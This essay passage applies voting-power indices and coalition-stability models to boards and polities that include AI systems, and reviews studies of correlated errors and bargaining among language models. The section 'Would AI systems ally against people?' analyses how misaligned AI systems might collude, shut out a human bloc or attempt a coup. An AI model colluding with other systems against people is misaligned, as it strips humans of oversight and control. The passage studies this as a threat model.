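These calculations assume that SKAI votes independently of the other members. But the government appoints the board, and its AI ministry owns the model SKAI uses. Suppose, for illustration, that the prime minister, the presidential aide and the fund's chief executive always vote together, while the four independent directors vote separately. Without SKAI, the government bloc has three votes out of seven and a Shapley-Shubik index of 3/5. If SKAI always joins it, the bloc has four votes out of eight and its index rises to 4/5. The four independent directors could pass a proposal together before SKAI was added, but now they would need the bloc's support.

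No published evidence shows that SKAI follows the government's instructions when it votes. The example shows why an AI seat's formal power of one vote can understate its effect on a board.

### Several seats running one model

On a hypothetical board with nine seats, a proposal needs five votes to pass. Some seats belong to AI systems that run the same model and always vote together, while the human members vote separately.

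If all nine members voted independently, each would be decisive when exactly four of the other eight voted in favour. That happens in 70 of 256 combinations, so each member's Banzhaf index would be 0.27.

Suppose that three seats belong to an AI bloc. From one person's point of view, the other voters are five people and a bloc with three votes, which can combine in 64 ways. The person is decisive when the others in favour have exactly four votes:

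- The AI bloc and one of the five other people are in favour, which can happen in five ways.
- Four of the five other people are in favour and the AI bloc is against, which can also happen in five ways.

The person's Banzhaf index is therefore 10/64, or 0.16. This person still has the same seat and vote, but their chance of deciding a result has fallen by more than two-fifths. Three independent AI votes would usually split two to one and largely cancel out. A bloc's three votes always fall on the same side, so the other eight votes are less likely to divide equally.

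The Shapley-Shubik index depends on when the AI bloc joins. If it has a seats, where a is between one and four, it is pivotal when at least 5 − a and at most 4 people have joined before it. That covers a of the 10 − a possible positions, which gives:

Shapley-Shubik index of the AI bloc = a / (10 − a)

With three seats, the AI bloc has 3/7 of the power and the six people share the other 4/7. The table shows how these shares change as AI systems replace people.

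| AI seats | People's share of seats | People's combined Shapley-Shubik index | Each person's Banzhaf index | AI bloc's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one AI seat, people's share of power exactly equals their share of the seats. Each additional AI seat reduces their power by more than the one before, although their share of the seats falls by the same 11 percentage points each time. The same thing happened to scattered token holders facing one large bloc.

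With four AI seats, people still have a majority of the seats but only a third of the power. The AI bloc needs one person's support to pass a proposal, while the people must all agree, all five of them, to pass one without the bloc.

### When people vote together

The five people would have all the power if they also voted as a bloc. The next table gives people's combined Shapley-Shubik index for different blocs.

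| People and AI seats | Everyone votes separately | Only AI seats form a bloc | Only people form a bloc | Both form blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |

Coordination can matter as much as the number of seats. Five people have a third of the power if they vote separately against an AI bloc, but four people who vote together have two-thirds of it if the five AI seats vote separately. If the AI seats have a majority and vote as a bloc, people have no power, even if they vote together.

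Individual members can also gain from a human bloc. Suppose the five people meet before each board vote, decide by majority among themselves and all vote the same way. Each person decides the outcome when the other four split equally, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes. Each person's Banzhaf index is then 0.38, compared with 0.06 if they vote separately against the four-seat AI bloc.

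This arrangement would be hard to maintain. If the people decided among themselves, by three to two, to support a proposal that the AI bloc opposed, either of the two who lost could defeat it by voting against it. With six people and three AI seats, the human bloc could still win with one defection but not with two.

Company directors may also be unable to promise their votes, because the job requires them to use their own judgement. The Kazakh regulator made a similar point about independent directors. Several copies of one AI model could vote alike without a promise or meeting, which would give them an advantage over people who had to negotiate a common position.

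### Do AI models make the same choices?

If the AI seats all run the same model with the same instructions and documents, it is reasonable to treat them as one bloc. Two copies could still vote differently on a close question, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

Shared settings can also make a model's mistakes occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of test questions that language models tended to get right or wrong together. Within one model, this pattern appeared when every question in a run shared the same random seed, which fixes the random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when answers were drawn independently. This suggests that how a board sets up its AI seats could affect how they vote, though it doesn't measure how often two copies agree on a given question.

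Seats that run different models may still vote alike if the models are closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a collection of multiple-choice tests, two of Meta's Llama models matched 97 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. One of them also handles images and was based on a related language model. A board that bought these two models for separate seats might have little more than one independent opinion.

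Across three datasets, models tended to make more similar errors if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models may not make the seats more independent. These features explained between 34 and 62 per cent of the variation in how often pairs of models agreed on errors.

A wider range of models can share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. By comparison, if 15 voters were each right 75 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

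But the Colombian results also show that the 15 models did not act as one bloc. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. On about 14 per cent of questions, therefore, the majority vote was wrong but at least one model had the correct answer.

Ali's results are another reason for caution. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After correcting for this preference, Ali found only a marginal pattern, linked to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates. This is weak evidence that different models share particular gaps in knowledge, although they may still find the same questions difficult.

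The 87 per cent figure doesn't directly measure how often AI directors would vote together. It covers only cases in which models are wrong and ignores how often they fail on the same questions. On a yes-or-no proposal, two models that are both wrong always agree.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also captures how often failures coincide. Each model answers every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times. For each pair of models, the study compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of comparisons in which at least one model is wrong.

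The difference can be large. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the measure is 87 per cent. If their failures are independent, they are both wrong on only 1 per cent of questions and the measure is about 5 per cent.

The evidence supports treating copies of one model as a bloc, and perhaps closely related models as well. It supports assuming some correlation between models from different developers, but not a complete bloc. None of these studies tested board votes, where models might also differ in how much risk they accept or whose interests they put first.

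A rough calculation can allow for partial correlation. Suppose that the three AI seats on the nine-seat board vote as a bloc on a fraction r of proposals and independently on the rest, with each equally likely to vote yes or no. Any two of them then agree on (1 + r)/2 of proposals, and:

Each person's Banzhaf index = 0.27 − 0.12 × r

If any two AI seats agree 75 per cent of the time, r is one half, and each person's index is about 0.21, midway between the values for independent seats and a complete bloc. A board could estimate r before appointing AI members by giving each system the papers from past decisions, preferably close ones, and comparing the systems' votes.

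## Ruling coalitions that leave out the strongest member

AI directors that run the same model may vote alike without agreeing to, but members of a board or a government can also choose their partners. Power indices ignore this choice and count even coalitions whose members would refuse to work together. A member with a high index may therefore have no influence if the others form a ruling coalition without it.

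William Riker, an American political scientist, studied Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper while teaching at Lawrence College in Wisconsin, according to the National Academies' *William Harrison Riker*. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he tried to work out which coalitions would form. His size principle, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, states that people make coalitions as large as they think they need to win, and no larger. If five equal members compete for 120 dollars and the majority takes everything, three winners get 40 dollars each, but four would get 30 each.

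In its strict form, the principle holds only if one side's gain is the other side's loss, members can pay each other, and everyone is rational and fully informed. Members who are unsure how much support they have may recruit a few extra partners.

Riker's proof was open to question. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, examined how a coalition's total winnings relate to what each member gets. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, follows the dispute through a reply by Kenneth Shepsle and a later, largely unpublished proof by Richard McKelvey, and finds Riker's intuition stronger than his mathematics. In practice, a member who helps a coalition win also cannot be sure of keeping its place afterwards.

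### A majority that can expel the rest

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a model around this difficulty in 2008. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, give a simple version:

- Each member has some amount of power, which could stand for votes, money or soldiers.
- Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else.
- Expelled members lose their power, which passes to the remaining members in proportion to what they already have.
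- The remaining members can then expel one another under the same rule, until the expulsions stop.
- Those left at the end divide the gains in proportion to their power.
- Nobody can make a binding promise.

Members look ahead, so they will not help to expel someone if they would be next. A group is stable if it contains no smaller group that is itself stable and has more power than the rest of the members combined. In symbols, with x(M) for the combined power of group M:

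N is stable if no smaller stable group M within N has x(M) > x(N) − x(M)

A ruling coalition of one member is always stable. A coalition of two members with unequal power is unstable because the stronger can expel the weaker. A coalition of three unequal members is stable if none has more power than the other two combined. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

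Suppose A has 3 units of power, B has 4, C has 5 and D has 10. The total is 22, so a group needs more than 11 to expel the others.

| Group | Combined power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| D and any one other member | 13 to 15 | D expels its partner |
| D and any two other members | 17 to 19 | D expels both partners |
| A, B and C | 12 | No further expulsions |

D has 45 per cent of the power, more than any two of the others combined, so no one can safely join D. A, B and C therefore expel D. Once D has gone, they keep each other in check.

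Before the expulsion, D's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2, since D is pivotal unless it joins first or last. A, B and C each have an index of 1/6, which rises to 1/3 after the expulsion. C's share of the gains rises from 23 to 42 per cent.

Riker's size principle predicts the same group, because 12 is the smallest winning total. Under his principle, the members would leave D out to avoid sharing the gains with such a large partner, while in the later model they also fear that D would expel them.

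### People or an AI system as the strongest member

Suppose D is a human bloc and A, B and C are separate AI systems. If all four voted by coin toss, D's vote would decide the result three-quarters of the time. But if a majority can remove members, the three AI systems can together remove D. They do not need to share goals or trust each other's promises, because none of them can safely expel another.

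By the same reasoning, if D is an AI system and A, B and C are rival countries or companies run by people, the three rivals can shut D out even though it is twice as powerful as any of them. If A is instead a human bloc and the other three are AI systems, people keep their place in the ruling coalition with only 14 per cent of the power, as long as B and C need them against D.

People could be safer with a smaller share. If D is a human bloc with 2 units of power instead of 10, the total is 14. A, B and D then have 9 units together and none of them dominates the other two, so they expel C. People stay in the group with an index of 1/12, although they would have been expelled with 10 units and an index of 1/2.

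According to Egorov and Sonin, a group of equally powerful members is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). A human bloc would therefore be safe alongside two or six AI blocs of equal power, but not three. With three, there would be four blocs in total, any three of which could expel the fourth, and the model does not determine which bloc would be expelled.

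All this depends on the rule for expulsion. If expulsion required 85 per cent of the votes, as it does at the IMF, a human bloc with 45 per cent could prevent its own removal.

### Changing the numbers and the rules

Small changes in members' power can produce a completely different ruling group. When more than one stable group could win, members prefer the one with the least combined power, because each then gets a larger share of the gains.

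| A, B, C and D | D's share of power | D's Shapley-Shubik index | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 45% | 1/2 | A, B and C |
| 3, 4, 5, 11 | 48% | 1/2 | A, B and C |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 52% | 1 | D alone |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 40% | 1/2 | A, C and D |
| 3, 4, 5, 2 | 14% | 1/12 | A, B and D |

D loses everything with 11 units of power but rules alone with 13. (With exactly 12, D is level with the other three combined, and the slightest change in anyone's power settles the outcome.)

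Raising C's power from 5 to 8 also saves D, because C now has more power than A and B combined and could expel both of them once D was gone. A and B therefore have good reason not to help C expel D. Instead, A, C and D expel B. The size principle suggests a coalition of A and D, which could have won with 13 of the 25 units, but D would then have expelled A.

The indices do not change when C's power rises from 5 to 8, because the same coalitions win. But a member's safety also depends on how power is divided within a winning coalition.

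If agreements were binding, D could compete for a place in the ruling coalition. In the original example, A gets 25 per cent of the gains in a coalition with B and C. D could offer A 30 per cent, but without enforcement A would have no reason to believe the offer, because D could expel A once B and C were gone. If a court could enforce the offer, A might accept, and A and D could then expel B and C. But B and C could also make A a better offer, so D might still be left out. The result would depend on how the partners bargained over the gains.

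An expelled member might also keep some of its resources. A human bloc that lost its seat on a council could still own land or run power stations. If D kept all 10 units of its power after leaving, A, B and C would have to stay united, because no two of them together have more than 9. Any of them could then demand concessions by threatening to join D.

But D's remaining power could also hold an otherwise unstable coalition together. Suppose again that C has 8 units. C could not safely expel A and B while D, with 10 units, was still a threat from outside. A and B would then have less reason to fear C, and might agree to expel D after all. If expelled members could come back, the process would be more like coalition politics in a democracy, where, as Egorov and Sonin note, coalitions can form and dissolve repeatedly.

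### Stalin's successors

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the struggle to succeed Joseph Stalin, who died in March 1953. In Egorov and Sonin's account, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police for years, has 10, and Stalin has 20.

While Stalin is alive, all five keep their places. His four subordinates have 22 units between them and could remove him, but the other three would then turn on Beria, so Beria has no reason to take part. After Stalin's death, the three weaker men expel Beria. Historically, they had him arrested in June 1953, and he was dead by the end of the year.

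In this example, Stalin's death raises Beria's Shapley-Shubik index from 1/10 to 1/2 but also removes Beria's protection. A human bloc could be in a similar position. Suppose it has 10 units of power, the strongest AI system has 20, and three smaller AI systems have 3, 4 and 5. Shutting down the strongest system would greatly increase the human bloc's index, but it would also allow the three smaller systems to expel the human bloc.

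The Soviet case is more an illustration of the model than a test, because nobody measured these men's power and the numbers were fitted to a known outcome. The model fits later events less well. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed both of his former partners aside. The model can explain this only if the three men's relative power had changed.

Khrushchev's rise looks more like the pattern the economist Gordon Tullock expected. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Tullock thought a junta would lose members one by one, through failed plots or a successful one, until a single ruler was left. In their model, the expulsions can stop earlier because members refuse to join one that would put them in danger.

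Many ruling groups do stay large. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Newson and Trebbi, who studied elites in China and sub-Saharan Africa and rejected the idea that the winner takes everything. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi found that African ruling coalitions were relatively large and represented ethnic groups proportionally. Historians of Stalin's last decade also concluded that even he had to build a temporary coalition to act. This evidence counts against Tullock's prediction as a general rule, but it does not show that fear of later expulsions keeps these groups together. Rulers might instead share power to prevent rebellion or gain local support.

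### Would AI systems ally against people?

Some proposals for controlling powerful AI systems rely on rivalry between them. If their goals conflict, people might be able to reward one system for reporting on another. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that this would fail. (A misaligned system has goals that conflict with people's, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

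The essay compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers are old enemies, but they talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. They learn the tribe's plans and make each other offers it can't match. Similarly, AI systems might negotiate with each other much faster than with people. They might also inspect each other's code, or build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. People could not join such an agreement if they had no way to check what the successor would do.

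One argument against expecting such an alliance among AI systems is that their ability to coordinate should improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. Systems from different developers will probably have different goals, and even copies of one system might put their own interests first. On this view, people will probably hand over control when AI systems are only modestly better than people at coordinating. Flawless coordination would come later and would be a problem for more capable successors to solve. In the meantime, AI systems could get more of what they want by trading within the law than by fighting, which is wasteful and risky.

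A gradual change gives people warning, but they may not act on it. If the problem has no solution, handing it to successors would leave people unable to take back control. Systems that expected to lose a temporary advantage might also act quickly.

The 3-4-5-10 example raises another difficulty for the optimistic view, because an alliance does not need perfect coordination. A comment in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, an online discussion, argues that AI systems no better than people at coordinating would still probably attempt a coup once they were likely to succeed. Goedecke, on his blog, describes a model that identified how cooperating would help with its own task. He takes this as a sign that language models do not cooperate with other copies by default, but A, B and C need only this kind of self-interest to form an alliance.

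It is less obvious why every AI system would prefer other AI systems to people as coalition partners. A single defector could expose the plan, and people could offer it a contract that the courts would enforce. Systems that planned to break the law could not use the courts to enforce their agreements with each other. But a later government might cancel the defector's contract, and a small group of people would find it hard to grant an AI system rights that others could not take away.

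Much of this dispute depends on who can make binding promises. If only people can, a human bloc with 10 units of power can guarantee A's place and expel B and C. If only AI systems can, A, B and C can act as one bloc. They could then expel people even when C has 8 units, because C could promise not to turn on A and B afterwards.

If no one can make binding promises, fast and uneven progress in AI could protect people for a while. If A and B expect C to grow from 5 units to 8, helping to expel people now would leave A and B unable to resist C later. This protection ends if C becomes stronger than everyone else combined, which in this example takes more than 17 units.

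### Rulers who need fewer supporters

AI systems could also weaken people's influence without joining any coalition, by making rulers less dependent on human supporters. In selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. Essential supporters are the smaller group within it whose backing the ruler needs to stay in power.

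The number of essential supporters affects how a ruler spends money. With 100 million dollars and 1,000 such supporters, a ruler can pay each of them 100,000 dollars. With 10 million supporters, the same money comes to 10 dollars each, so spending it on schools or roads that benefit everyone is likely to win more support.

It also affects loyalty. Suppose a challenger would choose 1,000 essential supporters at random from a selectorate of 100,000. A current supporter who helped the challenger would have a 1 in 100 chance of keeping a place. The challenger could promise more, but might break the promise after taking power, as D might in the earlier example. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) notes that supporters' difficulty in trusting a new leader is crucial to selectorate theory.

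Rulers have needed large numbers of soldiers, police, officials and workers. If AI systems did most of this work, a ruler might need only 100 essential supporters instead of 1,000. With the same selectorate, each supporter's chance of a place in a challenger's coalition would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which would make betrayal riskier. Most other people could keep their votes and property, but the ruler would have less and less reason to satisfy them. This resembles the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

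Egorov and Sonin explain that competent subordinates are useful to dictators but more likely to betray them. They cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. A competent AI system that always obeyed would reduce a ruler's need for people who might organise a coup.

However, automation could make the remaining supporters more powerful. A ruler who replaced an army with AI systems would depend on whoever maintained the models, the data centres and their electricity supply. If the ruler had 10 units of power and three such operators had 3, 4 and 5, the operators could together expel the ruler. The effect on loyalty is also uncertain, because if automation shrank the selectorate and the group of essential supporters by the same proportion, each supporter's chance of a place in a challenger's coalition would stay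 the same.

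## Bargaining experiments with people and with language models

The members of a winning coalition have to divide the gains. According to Gamson's law, which the American sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961, they do so in proportion to the votes each member contributes. Whoever builds the coalition therefore looks for the partner who brings the fewest votes but still completes a majority, because that partner takes the smallest share.

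In a bargaining model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, a random draw picks one member to propose how to divide a prize, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the process repeats until one passes. Members gain a large advantage from being the proposer, but extra votes help them only if those votes change which coalitions can win.

### Dividing 30 dollars

Suppose A and B have 45 votes each, C has 9, and a division of 30 dollars needs 50 votes to pass. Any two members can pass a division, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/3. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, solved the model for this case and then tested it.

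In the solution, each member expects 10 dollars on average before the first draw. A failed proposal puts everyone back in that position, so a member will accept any offer of 10 dollars or more. The proposer needs only one partner, offers that partner 10 dollars, offers the third member nothing and keeps 20. If all three are equally likely to propose and choose partners evenly, each of them is the proposer a third of the time, the partner a third of the time and left out a third of the time:

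Expected gain = 1/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 10 dollars

C does as well with 9 votes as A does with 45. The proposer gets 20 dollars, while the other two get 5 on average.

In real parliaments, large parties usually have a better chance of forming a government. Suppose that each member's chance of proposing matches its share of the votes, which is 5/11 for A and for B and 1/11 for C. If A and B still chose partners evenly, C would expect only about 6.40 dollars and would accept an offer below 10. That would make C the cheaper partner, so A and B would choose C more often until C expected 10 dollars again. They reach that point when they choose C 90 per cent of the time:

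C's expected gain = 1/11 × 20 + 10/11 × 0.9 × 10 = 10 dollars

Under Gamson's law, A and B would also prefer C as a partner, but they would pay C less. A and C have 54 votes together, so C would get 9/54 of the prize, or 5 dollars, and A would get 25. If A chose B instead, they would get 15 dollars each.

A human bloc in C's position, facing two AI blocs, would have 9 per cent of the votes. It would receive a sixth of the prize under Gamson's law and a third, on average, under the Baron-Ferejohn model.

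The model predicts a much worse result for a member who can vote but never propose, if delay shrinks the prize. Suppose a human bloc and two AI blocs each have a third of the votes, only the AI blocs can make proposals, and the prize halves whenever a proposal fails. An AI bloc has to offer the humans only what they would expect from waiting. If the humans expect x dollars from the game, waiting is worth x/2, so they never get an offer above x/2. This means x can't be more than x/2, so x must be zero. The humans would be part of every winning coalition and have a third of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, yet they would receive nothing.

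### Unequal votes in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested the two theories on students at Ohio State University. Each student in a group of three controlled a block of votes and entered a proposal for dividing 30 dollars. The computer picked one proposal at random, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, there was a new draw. The students played ten rounds in changing groups and were each paid 8 dollars for taking part, plus their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Some came back for another session as experienced players.

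In some sessions, every player had 33 votes. In others, two players had 45 votes each and the third had 9, and their chances of proposing were either equal or in proportion to their votes. The table shows how experienced players behaved with unequal votes and proportional chances. The share figures come from a follow-up paper, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli's *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (2004), and cover coalitions in which only two players received money.

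| | Gamson's law | Baron-Ferejohn model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept by a proposer with 45 votes | 83% | 67% | 57% |
| Share this proposer gave a partner with 9 votes | 17% | 33% | 42% |
| Large players' proposals that included the small player | 100% | 90% | 77% |
| Large players' proposals that included the other large player | 0% | 10% | 47% |

(The last two results add up to more than 100 per cent because some proposals gave money to all three players.)

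Neither theory predicted the amounts well, but extra votes mattered as little as the Baron-Ferejohn model implies. Proposers with 45 votes kept about the same share as the 55 per cent that proposers kept in the sessions with equal votes. Those with 45 votes gave 43 per cent to partners who also had 45 votes, and almost the same to partners with 9. When everyone had an equal chance of proposing, large players included the small player in 61 per cent of their proposals and the other large player in 45 per cent. This gap could easily be due to chance, whereas Gamson's law predicts that large players would always choose the small player.

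Proposers kept less than the model predicts because the other players would have rejected smaller offers. Players rejected at least 97 per cent of offers below 10 dollars. They also rejected about half of the offers of exactly 10 dollars, which the model predicts they will accept. A proposer could therefore earn the most by offering a partner between 45 and 50 per cent of the prize, which is close to what proposers did. Generosity probably explains little of this, because players voted almost entirely according to their own share, with little regard for the player who got nothing.

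Shrinking the prize after each failed proposal helped proposers less than the model predicts. When the prize halved each time, the proposer's predicted share rose from 67 to 83 per cent. In their last three rounds, experienced proposers asked for 61 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the prize did not shrink. A human bloc that could not propose might therefore get more than the zero in the earlier example, if the AI blocs expected it to refuse a poor offer.

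Gamson's law also did poorly under different bargaining rules. In the follow-up paper's main experiment, three players divided 50 dollars by taking turns stating how much they wanted. Any majority whose demands came to 50 dollars or less could close the deal. Two players had two votes each and the third had one. Under Morelli's 1999 theory of such games, two partners will split the money equally, whatever their votes, while Gamson's law would give the one-vote player a third in a deal with a two-vote player.

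One objection to this test is that a party leader normally has to share the gains with the party's members. If a large party and a small one split the gains equally, each member of the large party gets less. To allow for this, in some sessions players with two votes kept only half of what their block won.

| What two-vote players took home | One-vote player's share, new players | One-vote player's share, experienced players |
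|---|---|---|
| All of their block's money | 51% | 49% |
| Half of their block's money | 42% | 46% |

When two-vote players took home only half of their share, the results moved towards Gamson's law at first, but much of this effect disappeared with practice. In these sessions, experienced one-vote players received an average share of 23 dollars, while two-vote players took home about 13. Over the last five rounds, no one-vote player's share was closer to Gamson's prediction than to an equal split.

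In all these experiments, any two players together could win, so each player had the same voting power. The results suggest that extra votes bring a player little if they add no power. The experiments did not test how closely gains follow a power index when players' power differs.

### Cabinet posts

Governments in Western Europe follow Gamson's law much more closely. In a coalition government, each party usually gets a share of the ministries close to its share of the coalition's seats in parliament. The prime minister's party tends to get slightly less than its share, even though one would expect it to benefit from making the proposal. In *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, Cutler et al. (2016) call the conflict between this pattern and the standard bargaining models a "notorious contradiction".

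Part of the pattern may come from how researchers analyse the data. Fréchette and colleagues simulated 198 elections in which every player followed the Baron-Ferejohn model exactly and had a chance of proposing in proportion to its votes. They then ran the kind of regression used on cabinets. Each extra percentage point of the winning coalition's votes that a player held went with an extra 0.40 points of the prize, although votes had no value of their own in the simulation. This was because players with more votes made the winning proposal more often. The same regression gave 0.37 for new players in the laboratory and 0.28 for experienced ones.

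In cabinet data, however, the figure is close to 1, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Fréchette and colleagues add that many parliaments have far more than three parties, which makes a party's seats a better guide to its real bargaining power.

Another explanation is that parties do not bargain as single units. In Cox's *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021), the negotiations must include every person or party faction that could deprive the coalition of its majority, and no one has a built-in advantage. A large party may contain more people whose support the coalition needs, which would help explain why it gets more ministries. Other researchers have proposed models in which voters limit the deals parties can accept.

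The pattern may also be less general than these explanations assume. Most studies use postwar data from the same 14 West European countries. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, compared 344 coalition cabinets from these countries with 476 from other postwar democracies, 285 from Europe between the wars and 111 from Indian states. They found that, after accounting for each party's seats, the prime minister's party received extra ministries in all three new groups.

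Even in the 14 countries, the evidence that the prime minister's party loses out is weak. Its disadvantage was no longer statistically significant when Bormann and colleagues compared parties within the same country or the same cabinet. When they measured each party's bargaining strength by its Banzhaf weight instead of its seats, the prime minister's party had an advantage in these countries too.

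These results fit the idea that proposing is valuable, but they do not support the whole Baron-Ferejohn model, because the prime minister's party gets its bonus on top of a share that still rises with its seats. Prime ministers' parties also do not always make the first proposal, and they may have other advantages.

If people and AI systems divided resources as West European parties divide ministries, the human share of resources would fall roughly as much as the human share of votes. If they bargained like the students in the experiments, a human bloc that fell from 45 votes to 9 would lose little, as long as any two blocs could still win. The experiments are the better test of whether votes matter in themselves, because the experimenters could change the votes and keep everything else the same. Cabinets may be a better guide to lasting institutions, where partners have members to satisfy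 and expect to bargain again.

### Language models as representatives

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same language model played three representatives. Each had one vote and instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose the final offer. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

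In 12 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the three groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight available plans would have made them all better off. Ali ran each game in two versions under each voting rule, which produced 24 final offers per rule. Fifteen offers passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups.

Unanimity protected every group from a loss, but it usually led to deadlock. The compromise almost never reached a vote. The representatives who could suggest alternatives never suggested it under unanimity, and the one who chose the final offer proposed it only twice.

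Ali then ran a simpler game with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had four plans, and an offer needed all three votes. Before the offer, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly asked for a different one. These were the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
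| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requesting representative voted no because its group would have received nine points less than under the fallback. The proposer's group therefore got 41 points, although the other compromise would have given it 57 and left everyone else better off.

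Two copies of the proposer played each of 60 games. Both saw the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. The proposer reached mutually beneficial agreements in 6 of the 60 games without the count and in 31 with it. Ali puts the increase at 41.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

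The voters did not see the count and had no trouble judging offers. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against the other 83. In all 60 games, that group's representative had also asked for a plan that would help everyone.

A proposer that picked a plan at random would have offered a mutual gain about half the time, so the count only raised Qwen to the level of chance. Without the count, Qwen did much worse because it usually offered its own group's best plan, which could not pass. It is unclear whether the count led Qwen to predict how the others would vote, since it could have succeeded by choosing any plan marked with a three. The students in Ohio came much closer to the offers that would earn them most, but they had many rounds of practice.

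The example also shows how much the right to propose can be worth. The requesting group could block any plan, but it received only 42 points. If its representative had chosen the offer, the group could have received 58, because the plan it wanted also benefited the other two.

Ali's paper is a single-author preprint, and its games were simple. Each experiment used one model in all three roles, the payoffs were known, and the representatives could not revise a rejected offer. The binding test of the count covered only Qwen under unanimity, so its effect under majority rule is unknown. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared. No people took part and every representative had one vote, so the results do not show how AI systems would treat people or members with fewer votes.

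Language models may also find it hard to settle on partners. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 form teams in 2,400 trials. The agents differed in their strengths in areas such as mathematics and logic, and larger teams had higher coordination costs. The researchers counted a set of teams as stable if no agent would have preferred to switch teams or work alone.

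With ordinary prompts, 41.8 per cent of the outcomes were stable. That rose to 58.4 per cent when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 73.2 per cent when they guided the agents through a structured comparison of possible teams. How people instruct AI systems could therefore affect whether alliances between those systems last. But these were much older models, and the agents were choosing teammates for a task. They did not vote or divide a prize.

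## RAND's model of decisive groups, and influence without a vote

The language models in Ali's bargaining games had votes, but an AI system can also influence decisions in which only people vote, for example by choosing the options they see. Moon and Boudreaux try to cover both situations in their report for RAND, an American research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision, to study which groups can settle the outcome. The report's published summary names its measures but gives no formulas, so the definitions below are the standard ones from social choice theory. The committees described are only illustrations.

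### Decisive coalitions

Social choice theory starts with each member's ranking of several options, not with a yes-or-no vote on one proposal. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, uses the term "social welfare function" for a rule that turns these rankings into a collective one. A group is decisive for option x over option y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the other members want. A group that is decisive for every pair of options is simply called decisive.

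If an odd number of members have one vote each and decide by simple majority, the winning coalitions are also the decisive ones. In other cases the two can differ, because a group may be decisive for one option but not for its alternative. At the IMF, changing the existing quotas takes 85 per cent of the votes, but the United States alone can keep them. It is therefore decisive for the status quo, although its votes fall far short of a winning coalition.

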